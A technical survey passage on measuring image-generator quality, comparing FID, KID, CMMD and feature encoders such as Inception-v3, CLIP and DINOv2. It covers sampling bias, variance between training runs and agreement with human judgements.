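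The second example is closer to real use, with 2,048 features and up to 100,000 images instead of one feature and ten images. Bińkowski and colleagues drew the features from normal distributions and set negative values to zero, which they found imitates Inception-v3's features reasonably well. The features were independent for one generator and correlated for the other. They again treated the real distribution as known exactly.

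| Generated images | FID, independent features | FID, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1133.7 | 1136.2 |
| 100,000 | 1128.0 | 1126.4 |
| True value | 1123.0 | 1114.8 |

The generator with correlated features is better, but the bias in its estimated score at 50,000 images is 21.4, compared with 10.7 for the other generator. The estimates ranked the two generators incorrectly in all 100 trials at 50,000 images and correctly in all 100 at 100,000. The standard deviations were at most 0.5, so repeating the measurement at 50,000 images would not have revealed the error.

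These distributions are artificial, and an FID above 1,000 is far worse than any useful generator would get. However, in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) compared two real GANs that differed only in their training runs, and found that which one had the lower FID depended on the number of images. They conclude that no comparison at a fixed number of images is reliable. That seems too strong, because the ranking reverses only if the difference in bias is larger than the true difference between the generators. This is a real concern for models with similar scores, but a generator that had plainly failed would still rank below a good one.

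### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

Most of the bias is proportional to $1/N$, and estimates at two sample sizes are enough to cancel that part. One way is to double the estimate at 100,000 images and subtract the one at 50,000. In the example with 2,048 features, this gives 1122.3 for independent features and 1116.6 for correlated ones. Both are within 2 points of the true values and in the right order.

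Chong and Forsyth use the same idea with more points. They generate 50,000 images and compute the FID on 15 random subsets, with sizes evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000. They then fit a straight line to the FIDs as a function of $1/N$ and take its value at $1/N = 0$, which corresponds to infinitely many images. To test the method, they use 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, and the predictions closely match the measured values.

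Choosing a GAN's input noise from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random draws do, can reduce the random error in FID. For BigGAN, this lowered the standard deviation of FID at 50,000 images from 0.056 to 0.042.

*Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) uses a related method that estimates the coefficient of $1/N$ directly from the images, without the repeated subsets, and subtracts the resulting bias. The method requires more images than features.

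Straight-line extrapolation leaves some bias, because the true curve also contains terms in $1/N^2$ and higher powers of $1/N$. Chen, Li and colleagues show that this remaining bias can grow as $d^3/N^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $N$ the number of samples. In a simulation with 5,000 features, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5, the ordinary estimate averaged 37.9. The straight-line extrapolation averaged −9.1, although a true FID can't be negative. Adding a $1/N^2$ term to the fit gave 6.9, and adding a $1/N^3$ term as well gave 4.8.

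Inception-v3 has fewer features, and its results are better. Chen, Li and colleagues tested seven ImageNet generators and compared the straight-line extrapolation with their new estimator, which uses separate batches of images to correct the higher-order terms. The two agreed closely at 300,000 images, but the ordinary estimate for the GAN StyleGAN-XL was still noticeably higher than both. They also found that an extrapolation with a $1/N^2$ term was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the straight line was with 50,000.

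The extrapolated FID is therefore a sensible default for Inception-v3 features and 50,000 images, but it corrects only for the number of generated images. Chong and Forsyth keep the reference set fixed, so any bias from having few real images remains.

### The price of averaging KID over small blocks

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, 2024), which introduced CMMD, lists MMD as unbiased and "sample efficient" and the Fréchet distance as neither. The usual MMD estimator is provably unbiased, but the number of images needed also depends on its variance. Chong and Forsyth suggest that KID's relatively high variance is why few researchers adopted it.

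In Bińkowski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, for example, the best generator by FID scored 37.5 and the next best 39.9, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3. Their KIDs were 0.026 and 0.027, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. FID appears to separate the two generators clearly, but their KIDs differ by only one standard deviation.

This comparison probably makes KID look worse than it is. The standard deviations appear to describe the spread across single subsets of 1,000 images, but each KID is an average over 100 subsets. Averaging 100 independent subsets would make the score ten times more precise, but these subsets share images. A pool of 25,000 images contains only 25 non-overlapping subsets of 1,000, so we expect the average to be around four or five times more precise than the score from a single subset.

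Small blocks also discard information. Splitting 50,000 images into separate blocks of 1,000 uses only 2% of the possible pairs. This loses little precision when the generated and real distributions clearly differ, because the standard deviation falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ either way. The loss is greatest for very good generators, whose distributions are nearly identical to the real one. The full estimate's standard deviation then falls as $1/N$, while that of an average over blocks of size $B$ falls only as $1/\sqrt{NB}$, which makes the block average about seven times as noisy in this example.

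Even an unbiased score can miss real differences with few images. In a simulation with 100 features and 100 images on each side, Chen reduced the spread of the generated features by 5% to 25%. A statistical test based on KID detected the change less than a quarter of the time. FID wasn't especially sensitive either. With 1,000 images, a test based on FID detected a 5% reduction three times out of four.

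### How much FID changes from one run to the next

A published FID depends on randomness in training as well as in sampling, because retraining a generator from scratch produces a slightly different one. *The FID Lottery* measured both effects on SiT, a family of transformers that generate images by a process closely related to diffusion. It trained the same model 25 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and computed each trained model's FID with ten different sampling seeds.

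The mean FID was 34.74. Changing the sampling seed gave a standard deviation of 0.137, while changing the training seed gave 0.438, about three times as much. The best of the 250 scores was 33.59 and the worst was 35.69, a gap of 2.10 between models trained with the same recipe.

Three random choices during training contributed to the spread. The standard deviation of the FID was 0.336 when only the noise added to the training images varied, 0.294 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.221 when only the order of the images varied. When all three were fixed, small numerical differences between runs still produced different weights, but the standard deviation was only 0.047.

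Larger models and longer training lowered the FID, and the standard deviation between training runs fell roughly in proportion. Across four model sizes and up to 2 million training steps, it stayed between 0.7% and 2.1% of the mean FID, with a median of 1.3%.

In different passages, *The FID Lottery* puts the smallest meaningful difference in FID between two models at 1.3%, 2%, and 3% to 4%. The strictest threshold is the right one for two models trained once each. If each FID has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $1.3\% \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.8%. Differences of more than 3.6% would then occur by chance in about one comparison in twenty. At an FID of 15, that threshold is about 0.54. Training each model five times and comparing the averages would lower the threshold to about 0.24.

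These percentages come from one family of models on one dataset, and *The FID Lottery* did not measure KID. The percentages may also be too small for generators with very low FIDs. Chong and Forsyth found a sampling standard deviation of 0.041 for StyleGAN at an FID of 4.33, which is about 1% of the score, compared with 0.4% for SiT.

### Comparing training and held-out scores

The spread between training runs matters when comparing training recipes. Checking whether one generator has overfitted involves only a single trained model, so the relevant errors are the bias and the random error from the choice of images. Both can distort the generalisation gap, which is the held-out score minus the training score.

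If the training and test sets differ in size, a generator's FID against each can differ even without overfitting. Suppose a generator has learned the true distribution of CIFAR-10 exactly and has copied nothing. Chen's figures imply that each set of $n$ images adds about $24{,}500/n$ to the FID. With 50,000 generated images, the expected FID is about 1.0 against the 50,000 training images but 2.9 against the 10,000 test images. This gap of about 2 looks like overfitting but comes entirely from the smaller test set. Extrapolating over the number of generated images wouldn't remove it.

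Drawing 10,000 training images at random fixes this by giving both scores the same number of real images. Both expected FIDs are then about 2.9, and the bias cancels. KID doesn't need equal numbers to avoid bias, but they still help because they give the two scores similar random errors.

It also helps to use the same generated images for the training and held-out scores, because chance errors from those images then partly cancel. Most of the remaining noise comes from which real images are in each set. On CIFAR-10, we can estimate it by splitting the training set into five groups of 10,000 and scoring the generator against each. If the held-out score differs from those five scores no more than they differ from one another, the gap is not evidence of overfitting. The generator may still be overfitting, because copying only a few training images may produce a gap smaller than the noise.

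A permutation test makes this comparison more formal. Chen uses one to compare real and generated images, shuffling the labels many times, recomputing the score each time, and counting how often the shuffled score is at least as extreme as the original. To test for overfitting, we could shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" in the same way, keeping the generated images fixed. If the generator had learned nothing specific to its training images, the two labels would be interchangeable, and the observed gap would be typical of the shuffled gaps.

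## Do the two distances rank generators differently?

Computed on the same features, FID and KID rank most trained generators in the same order. When they disagree, it is often because FID is biased in small samples. They can also fail together, as they did on a set of noise images that matched the mean and covariance of real photographs.

### Tests on deliberately damaged images

Xu and colleagues compared several scores on pictures of faces and bedrooms. Their encoder was ResNet-34, another network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each test scored 2,000 real images against a second set of 2,000 images that became steadily worse.

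They first replaced a growing share of the second set with images from DCGAN, an early GAN. Both the Fréchet distance and the MMD rose with that share. Both also rose when they mixed in random noise or CIFAR-10 pictures instead. But on bedroom images, the Inception Score improved as the share of generated images grew. Both distances also passed the tests described earlier, which simulated mode collapse and applied small shifts and rotations.

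Although both distances passed these tests, Xu and colleagues recommended MMD. It always distinguished real images from generated ones or noise, it needed few images, and its value for two sets of real images quickly approached zero. They also called the Fréchet distance a good metric "despite only modeling the first two moments". Each distance took about eight seconds to compute for 2,000 images, and most of that time was spent running the encoder.

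Using ResNet-34 probably helped the Fréchet distance here. It gives 512 features, a quarter as many as Inception-v3, so the bias at 2,000 images is much smaller. With Inception-v3, two sets of 2,000 real photographs can have an FID of about 24, and MMD's advantage at that sample size would be clearer.

### Agreement among trained generators

The two distances can pass the same tests and still rank generators differently, because two generators can have different faults. In practice, the rankings are usually close. FID and KID gave the same order for Bińkowski and colleagues' best and failed bedroom generators, and for their two best CIFAR-10 generators.

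Stein and colleagues tested this more broadly, on 41 generators: 13 trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on faces and 8 on bedrooms. For each encoder, they computed the Fréchet distance, its extrapolation to infinitely many images, and a kernel distance of the same kind as KID. The three were very highly correlated and gave essentially the same rankings. Stein and colleagues concluded that all three are sensible distances if the encoder is good.

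Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) tested finer distinctions between generators in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*. They sampled 100,000 images from Image-GPT, a model that gives the exact probability of every image it produces, and used them as the "real" data. They trained models of several sizes, saved each one every five epochs, and used different scores to rank the versions saved from epochs 15 to 45.

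Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two scores as the share of pairs of generators they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.85 for FID and KID, so they agreed on about 93% of pairs. It was 0.87 for FID and Clean FID, which differ only in how they resize images for the encoder. Changing the distance therefore affected the ranking about as much as changing the resizing method.

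Betzalel and colleagues knew the true distribution, so they could also compare each metric's ranking of the models with the ranking by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model. Kendall's τ was 0.70 for FID, 0.78 for KID and 0.81 for the extrapolated FID. Extrapolation reduces FID's bias, so KID's advantage over ordinary FID may come more from being unbiased than from its kernel. The test covered only 32×32-pixel images and models that provide likelihoods, which excludes GANs.

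Betzalel and colleagues were more pessimistic than Stein and colleagues, warning that a different score can give a significantly different ranking. The two findings are compatible because many of the models Betzalel and colleagues compared were versions of one another a few epochs apart, while the 41 generators in Stein and colleagues' study differed widely in design and quality.

### Disagreements about variety

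Chen's measurements show a pattern in the disagreements. DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, has a setting called classifier-free guidance. Stronger guidance makes images fit their class more closely but usually makes them less varied. Chen generated 500 images at each of four guidance strengths for six classes and compared them with real photographs of the same class.

The four guidance strengths give six pairs per class, or 36 in total. FID and KID order 33 of these pairs the same way. In the other three, FID is lower for the more strongly guided images and KID is lower for the less strongly guided ones. In one class, for example, raising the guidance from 1 to 2 lowered FID from 42.3 to 35.4 but raised KID from 0.0128 to 0.0140.

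The GAN BigGAN shows the same pattern. Truncation restricts a GAN's input noise to more typical values, which also reduces variety. With 450 images per set, mild truncation lowered BigGAN's FID from 90.0 to 88.7 but raised its KID from 0.0075 to 0.0108.

FID's bias probably explains most of this. Two sets of 450 real photographs from the same classes had an FID of 70.3, so most of BigGAN's score was sampling error. The bias is smaller for a less varied generator, and this reduction can outweigh the increase in FID from the lost variety. FID, KID and a Gaussian MMD all rose steadily with truncation when computed on 5,000 images from the face generator StyleGAN2-ADA. That test used the untruncated generator's images as the reference set, so it was easier than a comparison with photographs.

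### Faults that neither score ranks well

Chen also altered real features directly, which allows varying one fault at a time. The features came from Inception-v3 and were reduced to 128 dimensions. Each comparison used a mild and a severe version of the same fault, with 200 images per set. The table gives the percentage of 100 comparisons in which the severe version scored worse. A score unaffected by the fault would give about 50%.

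| Fault in the generated features | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 98 | 100 |
| Changed linear correlations | 100 | 100 |
| Noise in directions where real features vary little | 100 | 100 |
| Reduced spread | 27 | 64 |
| Nonlinear dependence between features | 45 | 61 |
| Skewness | 50 | 61 |
| Kurtosis | 52 | 48 |
| Two clusters in place of one | 55 | 59 |

For the last four faults, Chen restored the original mean and covariance after altering the features, so FID could vary only through sampling error. KID's cubic kernel responds to skewness in principle, but it gives third moments so little weight that KID ordered only 61% of the pairs correctly. Kurtosis depends on fourth moments, which KID doesn't compare.

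FID's result for reduced spread is worse than chance because shrinking the features also shrinks the bias, as in the BigGAN test.

MMD ordered more pairs correctly on these features with a different kernel. Averaged over the eight faults, FID ordered 66% of the pairs correctly, KID 74%, and an MMD with a sum of Gaussian kernels of several widths 88%. On its worst fault, this MMD ordered only 57% correctly.

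FID and KID also differ in how often they detect faults that both can measure. In tests on CIFAR-10 features with 200 images per set, KID detected a shifted mean 97% of the time and FID 67%. When two of the ten classes were missing, FID detected the fault slightly more often, 93% of the time against 88% for KID.

### Noise images with a better FID than photographs

Because FID depends on the mean and covariance, images that look nothing like photographs can also score well. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 pixels square. With the encoder fixed, Chen used gradient descent to adjust the pixels until the mean and covariance of the images' Inception-v3 features approached those of 512 ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, lower than the 58.6 for a separate set of 512 real photographs measured against the same reference set. When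 the experiment was repeated with CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the photographs scored 76.0.

KID also failed to detect the noise. It was 0.0000086 for the real photographs and −0.000052 for the noise, both practically zero. When the first two moments match, only KID's third-moment term remains, and its weight is very small. The value for the noise is slightly negative because the estimator corrects for chance differences between samples, which the optimisation had already removed.

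The comparison overstates the noise images' advantage. The real photographs' score of 58.6 is entirely sampling error. This error is smaller for the noise images because Chen fitted them to the same photographs that later served as the reference set. The noise images would probably not score better than real photographs against a new reference set, though they might still score much better than noise should.

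Another of Chen's experiments shows that such fitting is not the whole explanation. It used features drawn from a fixed two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features. With 25,000 fresh samples per set, the FID between these and real features was 2.00, compared with 1.99 between two sets of real features. More images would not help FID distinguish the two distributions, because the true FID between them is zero.

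ZID, a score introduced by Chen, did flag the noise images. It combines Gaussian-kernel comparisons at two widths with a comparison based on the ranks of nearest neighbours, and scales each result by how much it varies when the labels "real" and "generated" are shuffled. ZID was 0.86 for the photographs and 17.2 for the noise. None of 499 random shuffles of the noise and reference labels gave a score that high.

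This doesn't show that a Gaussian MMD alone would have flagged the images. ZID also uses the difference between the two sets' average within-set similarities. MMD adds those averages, so a rise in one can offset a fall in the other. In the noise test, the difference indicated too little spread with the wider kernel and too much with the narrower one.

### CMMD and the choice of kernel

The worked example with one feature showed that a Gaussian kernel can detect a difference that both FID and KID miss, and the same can happen with more features. *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) compares a two-dimensional normal distribution with an equal mixture of four narrower ones, centred at $(\lambda,0)$, $(0,\lambda)$, $(-\lambda,0)$ and $(0,-\lambda)$. If the single distribution has variance 1 in each direction and each of the four has variance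 $1-\lambda^2/2$, the single distribution and the mixture have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero.

KID's kernel also gives zero, again because both distributions are symmetric. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the squared MMD is about 0.001 at $\lambda = 1$ and rises to 0.049 at $\lambda = \sqrt{2}$, where each of the four clusters has shrunk to a single point.

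CMMD applies a Gaussian-kernel MMD to features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Jayasumana proposed it because FID assumes normally distributed features, needs large samples, and relies on Inception-v3, which represents the varied output of text-to-image models poorly.

One experiment used VQGAN, a network that converts an image to a grid of codes and back. Replacing a growing share of the codes with random ones made the images visibly worse. CMMD rose throughout, but FID fell at first, which would normally mean the images had improved.

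Another experiment compared the text-to-image model Muse with a version that stopped its refinement steps early. Human raters preferred the full model's image in 92.5% of comparisons and the shortened version's in 6.9%. CMMD also ranked the full model better, at 0.721 against 0.951 for the shortened version. FID ranked the shortened version better, at 18.42 against 21.40 for the full model. Extrapolating FID to infinitely many images left its ranking unchanged, so bias from the number of images was not the cause.

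These experiments show that CMMD can correct errors in FID's rankings, but they don't identify the kernel as the reason, because CMMD also changes the encoder. The width of its kernel suggests that the encoder matters more. CMMD's standard implementation scales each CLIP vector to length 1 and sets the width to 10. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so every similarity lies between 0.98 and 1. For such vectors,

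$$k(x,y) = e^{-1/100}\,e^{(x\cdot y)/100} \approx e^{-1/100}\left(1 + \frac{x\cdot y}{100} + \frac{(x\cdot y)^2}{20{,}000}\right).$$

The second-degree term has 1/200 of the weight of the first-degree term, so CMMD is nearly proportional to the squared distance between the two mean CLIP vectors. Its kernel is characteristic in theory, but it gives very little weight to the higher moments that distinguish the four clusters from the single distribution.

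Lee and Pak studied a different failure of FID, its tendency to worsen with extra denoising steps on some reference datasets. They changed the distance and the encoder separately. The effect of extra steps still depended on the dataset when they used KID on the same features, and when they kept the Fréchet distance but changed the encoder to DINOv2, a network trained without labels.

Neither change alone removed this failure. The test is weaker evidence about Gaussian kernels, because KID uses a cubic kernel. But Stein and colleagues found that Fréchet and kernel distances also agreed closely on CLIP features. This result and the calculation above make CLIP the more likely source of CMMD's better agreement with human raters.

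### Why better images can get a worse score

Lee and Pak link the direction of the trend to how tightly the reference dataset's features cluster, measured by the average logarithm of the distance from an image to its 80th nearest neighbour. This density measure accounted for 71% of the variation in FID's trend across datasets, 76% for KID and 83% for the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features. FID was more likely to improve with extra steps when the dataset was dense, as with faces. The percentages are rough because they come from only six datasets, and other differences between faces and mixed scenes could explain the pattern.

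They also separated precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, from recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. On the face dataset FFHQ, precision accounted for 99% of the variation in FID and recall for 67%. On ImageNet, precision accounted for 69% and recall for 95%. Extra steps can therefore improve individual images but worsen FID if the images cover less of the variety in a mixed dataset.

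Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, trace the change to particular directions in the feature space. The Fréchet distance is the average squared movement under the best map $T$ from the real Gaussian to the generated one. Counting only the movement of a real feature vector $x$ along a direction $w$ of length 1 gives

$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x - T(x)))^2\big].$$

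These contributions add up to the total distance over any full set of perpendicular directions. A direction can contribute even when the real and generated features have the same mean and variance along it. In the earlier example of two features with opposite correlations, each feature's direction contributes half of the FID, because the map has to move points along both directions to change the correlation.

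Lee and Kim compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 30,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday scenes. With 50 denoising steps, the FID was 14.6. One direction out of 2,048 contributed 24% of it, and the next two contributed 3.8% and 2.5%. The leading direction was almost the same as the difference between the mean feature vectors.

To interpret this direction, they used CLIP to find photographs that matched opposing descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each concept, they took the difference in mean Inception-v3 features between the two groups as its direction. A weighted combination of these concept directions matched the leading direction fairly well (cosine similarity 0.74), and simplicity of composition had the largest weight. Stable Diffusion's images tended to show simpler scenes with fewer objects than COCO's photographs.

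Increasing the steps from 15 to 50 moved the generated images further towards simple compositions. The leading direction, labelled "simplicity", accounted for two thirds of the resulting rise in FID, but the direction built from the simplicity descriptions alone accounted for about two fifths.

The extra steps changed the average generated image in a similar way for all six reference datasets. Along the leading direction, this change moved the generated images away from the photographs in COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K (another set of captioned scenes), and FID rose. It moved them closer to the images in the two face datasets, and FID fell. For MJHQ-30K, a set of polished AI-generated images, smaller improvements in many other directions cancelled the effect of the leading direction. Each comparison also used captions suited to its reference dataset as prompts, so the datasets' shapes may not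 fully explain the differences in FID.

A shift in the mean also explains why replacing FID with KID didn't help. Both scores compare means, and both ranked shifted means almost perfectly in Chen's tests. Stable Diffusion's images have simpler compositions than COCO's photographs, so a good distance measure should increase as the compositions differ more, even if each picture looks better.

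## How much depends on the network that supplies the features?

Replacing FID with KID changes few rankings, because both scores use the same features. Changing the encoder can have a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues took one ImageNet generator, pMF-B, and computed its Fréchet distance from the training photographs with six encoders. With Inception-v3, this distance was about twice that of the real validation photographs. The ratio was 23 with CLIP and 31 with SigLIP2, both of which are trained on images and text.

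The division is necessary because raw distances from different encoders are on different scales. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) reports the distance between ImageNet's validation and training photographs as 1.68 with Inception-v3, 5.60 with CLIP and 14.19 with DINOv2. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of microscope images of tissue, found that the distance for the same comparison varied about thirty-fold across six encoders, and that encoders with more features did not consistently give larger distances.

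### What each training task preserves

An encoder's training task determines which differences between images it has to represent and which it can ignore.

Inception-v3 was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that only one linear layer separates the network's features from the class scores. The features therefore correspond almost directly to ImageNet classes, and they can omit anything that doesn't help to tell those classes apart.

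CLIP learned to predict which caption belongs to which image. Captions usually name the main objects and seldom describe texture or fine detail, so this training does little to make the network preserve them.

DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without labels or captions. Its main training method is self-distillation, in which two networks receive different views of the same image, such as two crops, and one learns to predict the other's output. This teaches the network to ignore whatever differs between the views.

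A masked autoencoder (MAE) receives an image with some patches hidden and learns to fill in the missing pixels. To do that, it has to represent colours, textures and positions as well as objects.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used heatmaps to show how class labels affect FID. They added one image to a set of 49,999 generated images and calculated which parts of it most influenced FID. For portraits, these parts were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people, so Inception-v3 assigns portraits to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard", and the heatmaps highlighted the areas where those objects would be. For pictures of cats, which have their own ImageNet classes, the heatmaps were better centred on the animal.

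Stein and colleagues made the same kind of heatmap for other encoders. CLIP's heatmaps highlighted a few main objects, such as beds, or the eyes and lips in a portrait. DINOv2's covered the main objects and the overall structure of the image, while MAE's spread widely over textures and shapes.

A few heatmaps are limited evidence, but a numerical test gave similar results. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. For the training photographs of a single ImageNet class, it averaged 15.9 with DINOv2, 13.7 with CLIP, 6.0 with Inception-v3 and 1.1 with MAE. Using the pixels of shrunken images instead of features also gave 1.1. Across classes, MAE's scores rose and fell with the variety of the pixels. Of the transformer encoders that Stein and colleagues compared, CLIP had the scores that followed pixel variety least closely.

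Another test compared encoders with a dataset of human judgements about which of two distorted image patches was closer to the original. MAE and data2vec, which both learn from masked images, agreed most with people, and SimCLRv2 agreed least. SimCLRv2 is trained to treat heavily distorted versions of an image as equivalent, so it had learned to ignore many of the differences that people were judging.

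The choice of network also affects scores for video. Lee and Kim examined a Fréchet distance that barely responds to flicker when its features come from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions. The same distance responds more strongly with features from VideoMAE-v2, which was trained to fill in masked parts of videos.

### Lowering FID without better images

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested whether matching ImageNet classes was enough to improve FID, using StyleGAN2, a GAN, trained on the face dataset FFHQ. They recorded Inception-v3's top predicted class for each of 50,000 real portraits, then selected generated portraits until every class had the same number of images as in the real set.

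In a stronger test, they generated 250,000 candidates and gave each one a weight. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise FID, then drew 50,000 images with probabilities proportional to the weights. Neither test changed the generator or any image. The table gives the Fréchet distance for each selection, computed with four encoders.

| Encoder | Random selection | Classes matched | Weights optimised |
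|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet labels) | 6.11 | 5.59 | 3.85 |
| SwAV (ImageNet photographs, no labels) | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.64 |

Optimising the weights lowered FID by 66% on these faces, and by 42% to 72% across five datasets. KID fell just as clearly, although the optimisation didn't target it. Yet visible flaws were about as common in images with large weights as in images with small weights.

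The selection brought the numbers of bow ties and seat belts closer to those in the real images, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues accept that the set may have improved slightly. But a 66% reduction in FID would normally indicate a major advance, and the distance on CLIP features fell by only 4%. The CLIP distance can respond to visible improvement, since it fell by about 40% in another comparison where the images did look better.

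Sampling error can't explain most of the reduction either. The optimisation lowered FID by 3.5 points, and Chen's figures for other datasets suggest that sampling error contributes about 1 point to an FID computed from 50,000 images on each side.

The same problem can arise by accident. Projected FastGAN's discriminator uses a network pretrained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 at similar FIDs and found that Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces. StyleGAN2 scored clearly better when the distance was computed on CLIP features. They suspect that the pretrained discriminator taught Projected FastGAN's generator to reproduce ImageNet-like details that improve FID.

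They still consider FID dependable for following a training run, and usually for tuning one model's settings. It is riskier for comparing models that differ in architecture or training method.

### How people ranked diffusion models and GANs

Stein and colleagues tested which generators produce the most realistic images by asking 1,036 people to tell generated images from real ones. The experiment covered the same 41 generators on which Stein and colleagues compared the distances, with at least 25 participants per generator and more than 207,000 responses in total. After 40 practice images, each participant saw 100 real training images and 100 generated ones in random order and judged whether each was real or fake. A generator's score was the share of wrong answers, so a generator whose images were indistinguishable from real ones would score 50%.

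The results for six generators of bedroom pictures show how far FID can depart from these judgements:

| Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
| Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 2.65 | 21.7% |
| iDDPM | Diffusion | 4.54 | 29.7% |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 5.18 | 26.7% |

Participants made more mistakes with every diffusion model than with any GAN. The same was true of the six diffusion models and three GANs trained on ImageNet. Yet the GAN had the lower FID in 19 of the 27 pairs of a diffusion model and a GAN trained on the same dataset.

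The effect that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues described may explain part of this. Three of the six GANs (the two Projected GANs and StyleGAN-XL) come from a line of work that uses networks pretrained on ImageNet during training. These three had the lower FID in 10 of their 12 pairs. The other three had the lower FID in 9 of 15, so the disagreement is weaker without pretraining but doesn't disappear.

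DINOv2 features removed most of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, for example, StyleGAN-XL had an FID of 1.87 and the diffusion model LSGM had 2.12. With DINOv2, the distances were 204.6 and 148.3, which reversed the order. The human error rates, 39.9% for StyleGAN-XL and 43.7% for LSGM, agreed with the DINOv2 order. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which Inception-based scores correlated strongly with human judgement overall.

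Faces were an exception to the advantage of diffusion models. Participants' judgments of them did not differ significantly between the two types of model, but the experiment included only one diffusion model trained on faces.

FID also measures variety, which people can't judge from one image at a time, so a generator with varied but less realistic images could justifiably have a good FID. Stein and colleagues used Vendi scores for each ImageNet class to check this. GigaGAN matched the variety of real photographs less closely than most diffusion models did, yet it had a lower FID than several of them, so variety doesn't explain its good FID.

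The Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features still responds to variety. Stronger guidance raised the human error rate for the diffusion model DiT-XL-2 from 28.6% to 33.0%, but lowered its average Vendi score within a class from 14.2 to 5.6. The Fréchet distance worsened.

Scores based on CLIP and MAE features also matched human judgement much better than those based on Inception-v3, provided the CLIP network was large enough. Scores from the smaller CLIP-B/32 correlated much less with human judgement on ImageNet. DreamSim, an ensemble of encoders tuned to match human judgements of similarity, did well on the other datasets but not on ImageNet. Choosing an encoder by its training task alone is therefore unreliable.

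Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2 because its heatmaps covered both objects and overall structure, and because distances computed from its features agreed with human judgement. DINOv2 also needed fewer images, since its relative error with 20,000 was about the same as Inception-v3's with 50,000.

### Why a random network can work

In earlier work, Xu and colleagues repeated their tests of mixing real images with DCGAN's output, using a ResNet-34 with random weights. The MMD still rose as the share of generated images grew, which seems to suggest that the encoder hardly matters. But the full Wasserstein distance became unstable, and a nearest-neighbour test separated real and generated images less clearly.

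Even random filters respond to edges and textures, and DCGAN's images differ from photographs in basic properties like these. Xu and colleagues' result with a random network shows that MMD can detect an early GAN's output without learned features. It doesn't show that random features can rank two good generators, whose differences are subtler, or that such a ranking would match human judgments. They didn't use the random network in their tests of mode collapse, small shifts or overfitting.

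Xu and colleagues found that replacing ResNet-34 with Inception or VGG had little effect. All three networks were trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so the finding may not hold for encoders trained on a different task.

### Objections to DINOv2 as the new standard

Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) use DINOv2 features for the main score in *GPIC*, a benchmark with 100 million training images. They compare 50,000 generated images with a million held-out photographs. They chose DINOv2 partly because its distance, unlike FID, was higher for every ImageNet generator they evaluated than for real held-out photographs, including generators that had used DINOv2 features in training.

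Replacing FID's encoder with a better one doesn't fix problems that come from the Fréchet distance itself. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) object in *The Fault in Our Metrics* that the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features, like FID, combines realism and variety in one number.

Their own experiment helps separate faults in the feature network from faults in the score. They encoded 5,000 photographs with part of Stable Diffusion, added increasing noise to the codes and decoded them into visibly damaged images. Precision and recall on DINOv2 features stayed at 1.00, the best possible score, but the average distance in those features from a damaged image to its nearest clean photograph rose from 31.4 to 35.0. The features therefore reflected the damage, but precision missed it because it checks only whether an image falls within a certain radius of a real one.

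The earlier problem with Stable Diffusion's simple compositions also remains with DINOv2. Lee and Kim found that simplicity of composition was still the leading direction, though its share of the distance fell from 24% to 14%.

Another objection is that a generator can score well because it was trained with the scoring encoder or a close relative. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) trained one generator to match features derived from Inception-v3. It had a good FID, but when scored with CLIP or DINOv2 it did worse on nearly every measure than generators trained with features from self-supervised networks. Because some of the other generators had used features from DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, the paper treats only CLIP as a strictly independent check.

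For the same reason, *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) considers CMMD more independent than a DINOv2 distance for scoring a generator that works in a space built on DINOv2 features. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* trains with three encoders and evaluates with three others, including DINOv2 and CLIP.

Yang and colleagues prefer to average the ratios from six encoders, which can change a ranking considerably. Drift-L has a better FID than PixNerd-XL (1.43 against 2.10) but a worse average ratio (10.5 against 5.0). Averaging makes the score depend less on one encoder's weaknesses, but it still depends on which six encoders are chosen. Yang and colleagues say that the average should not replace human evaluation.

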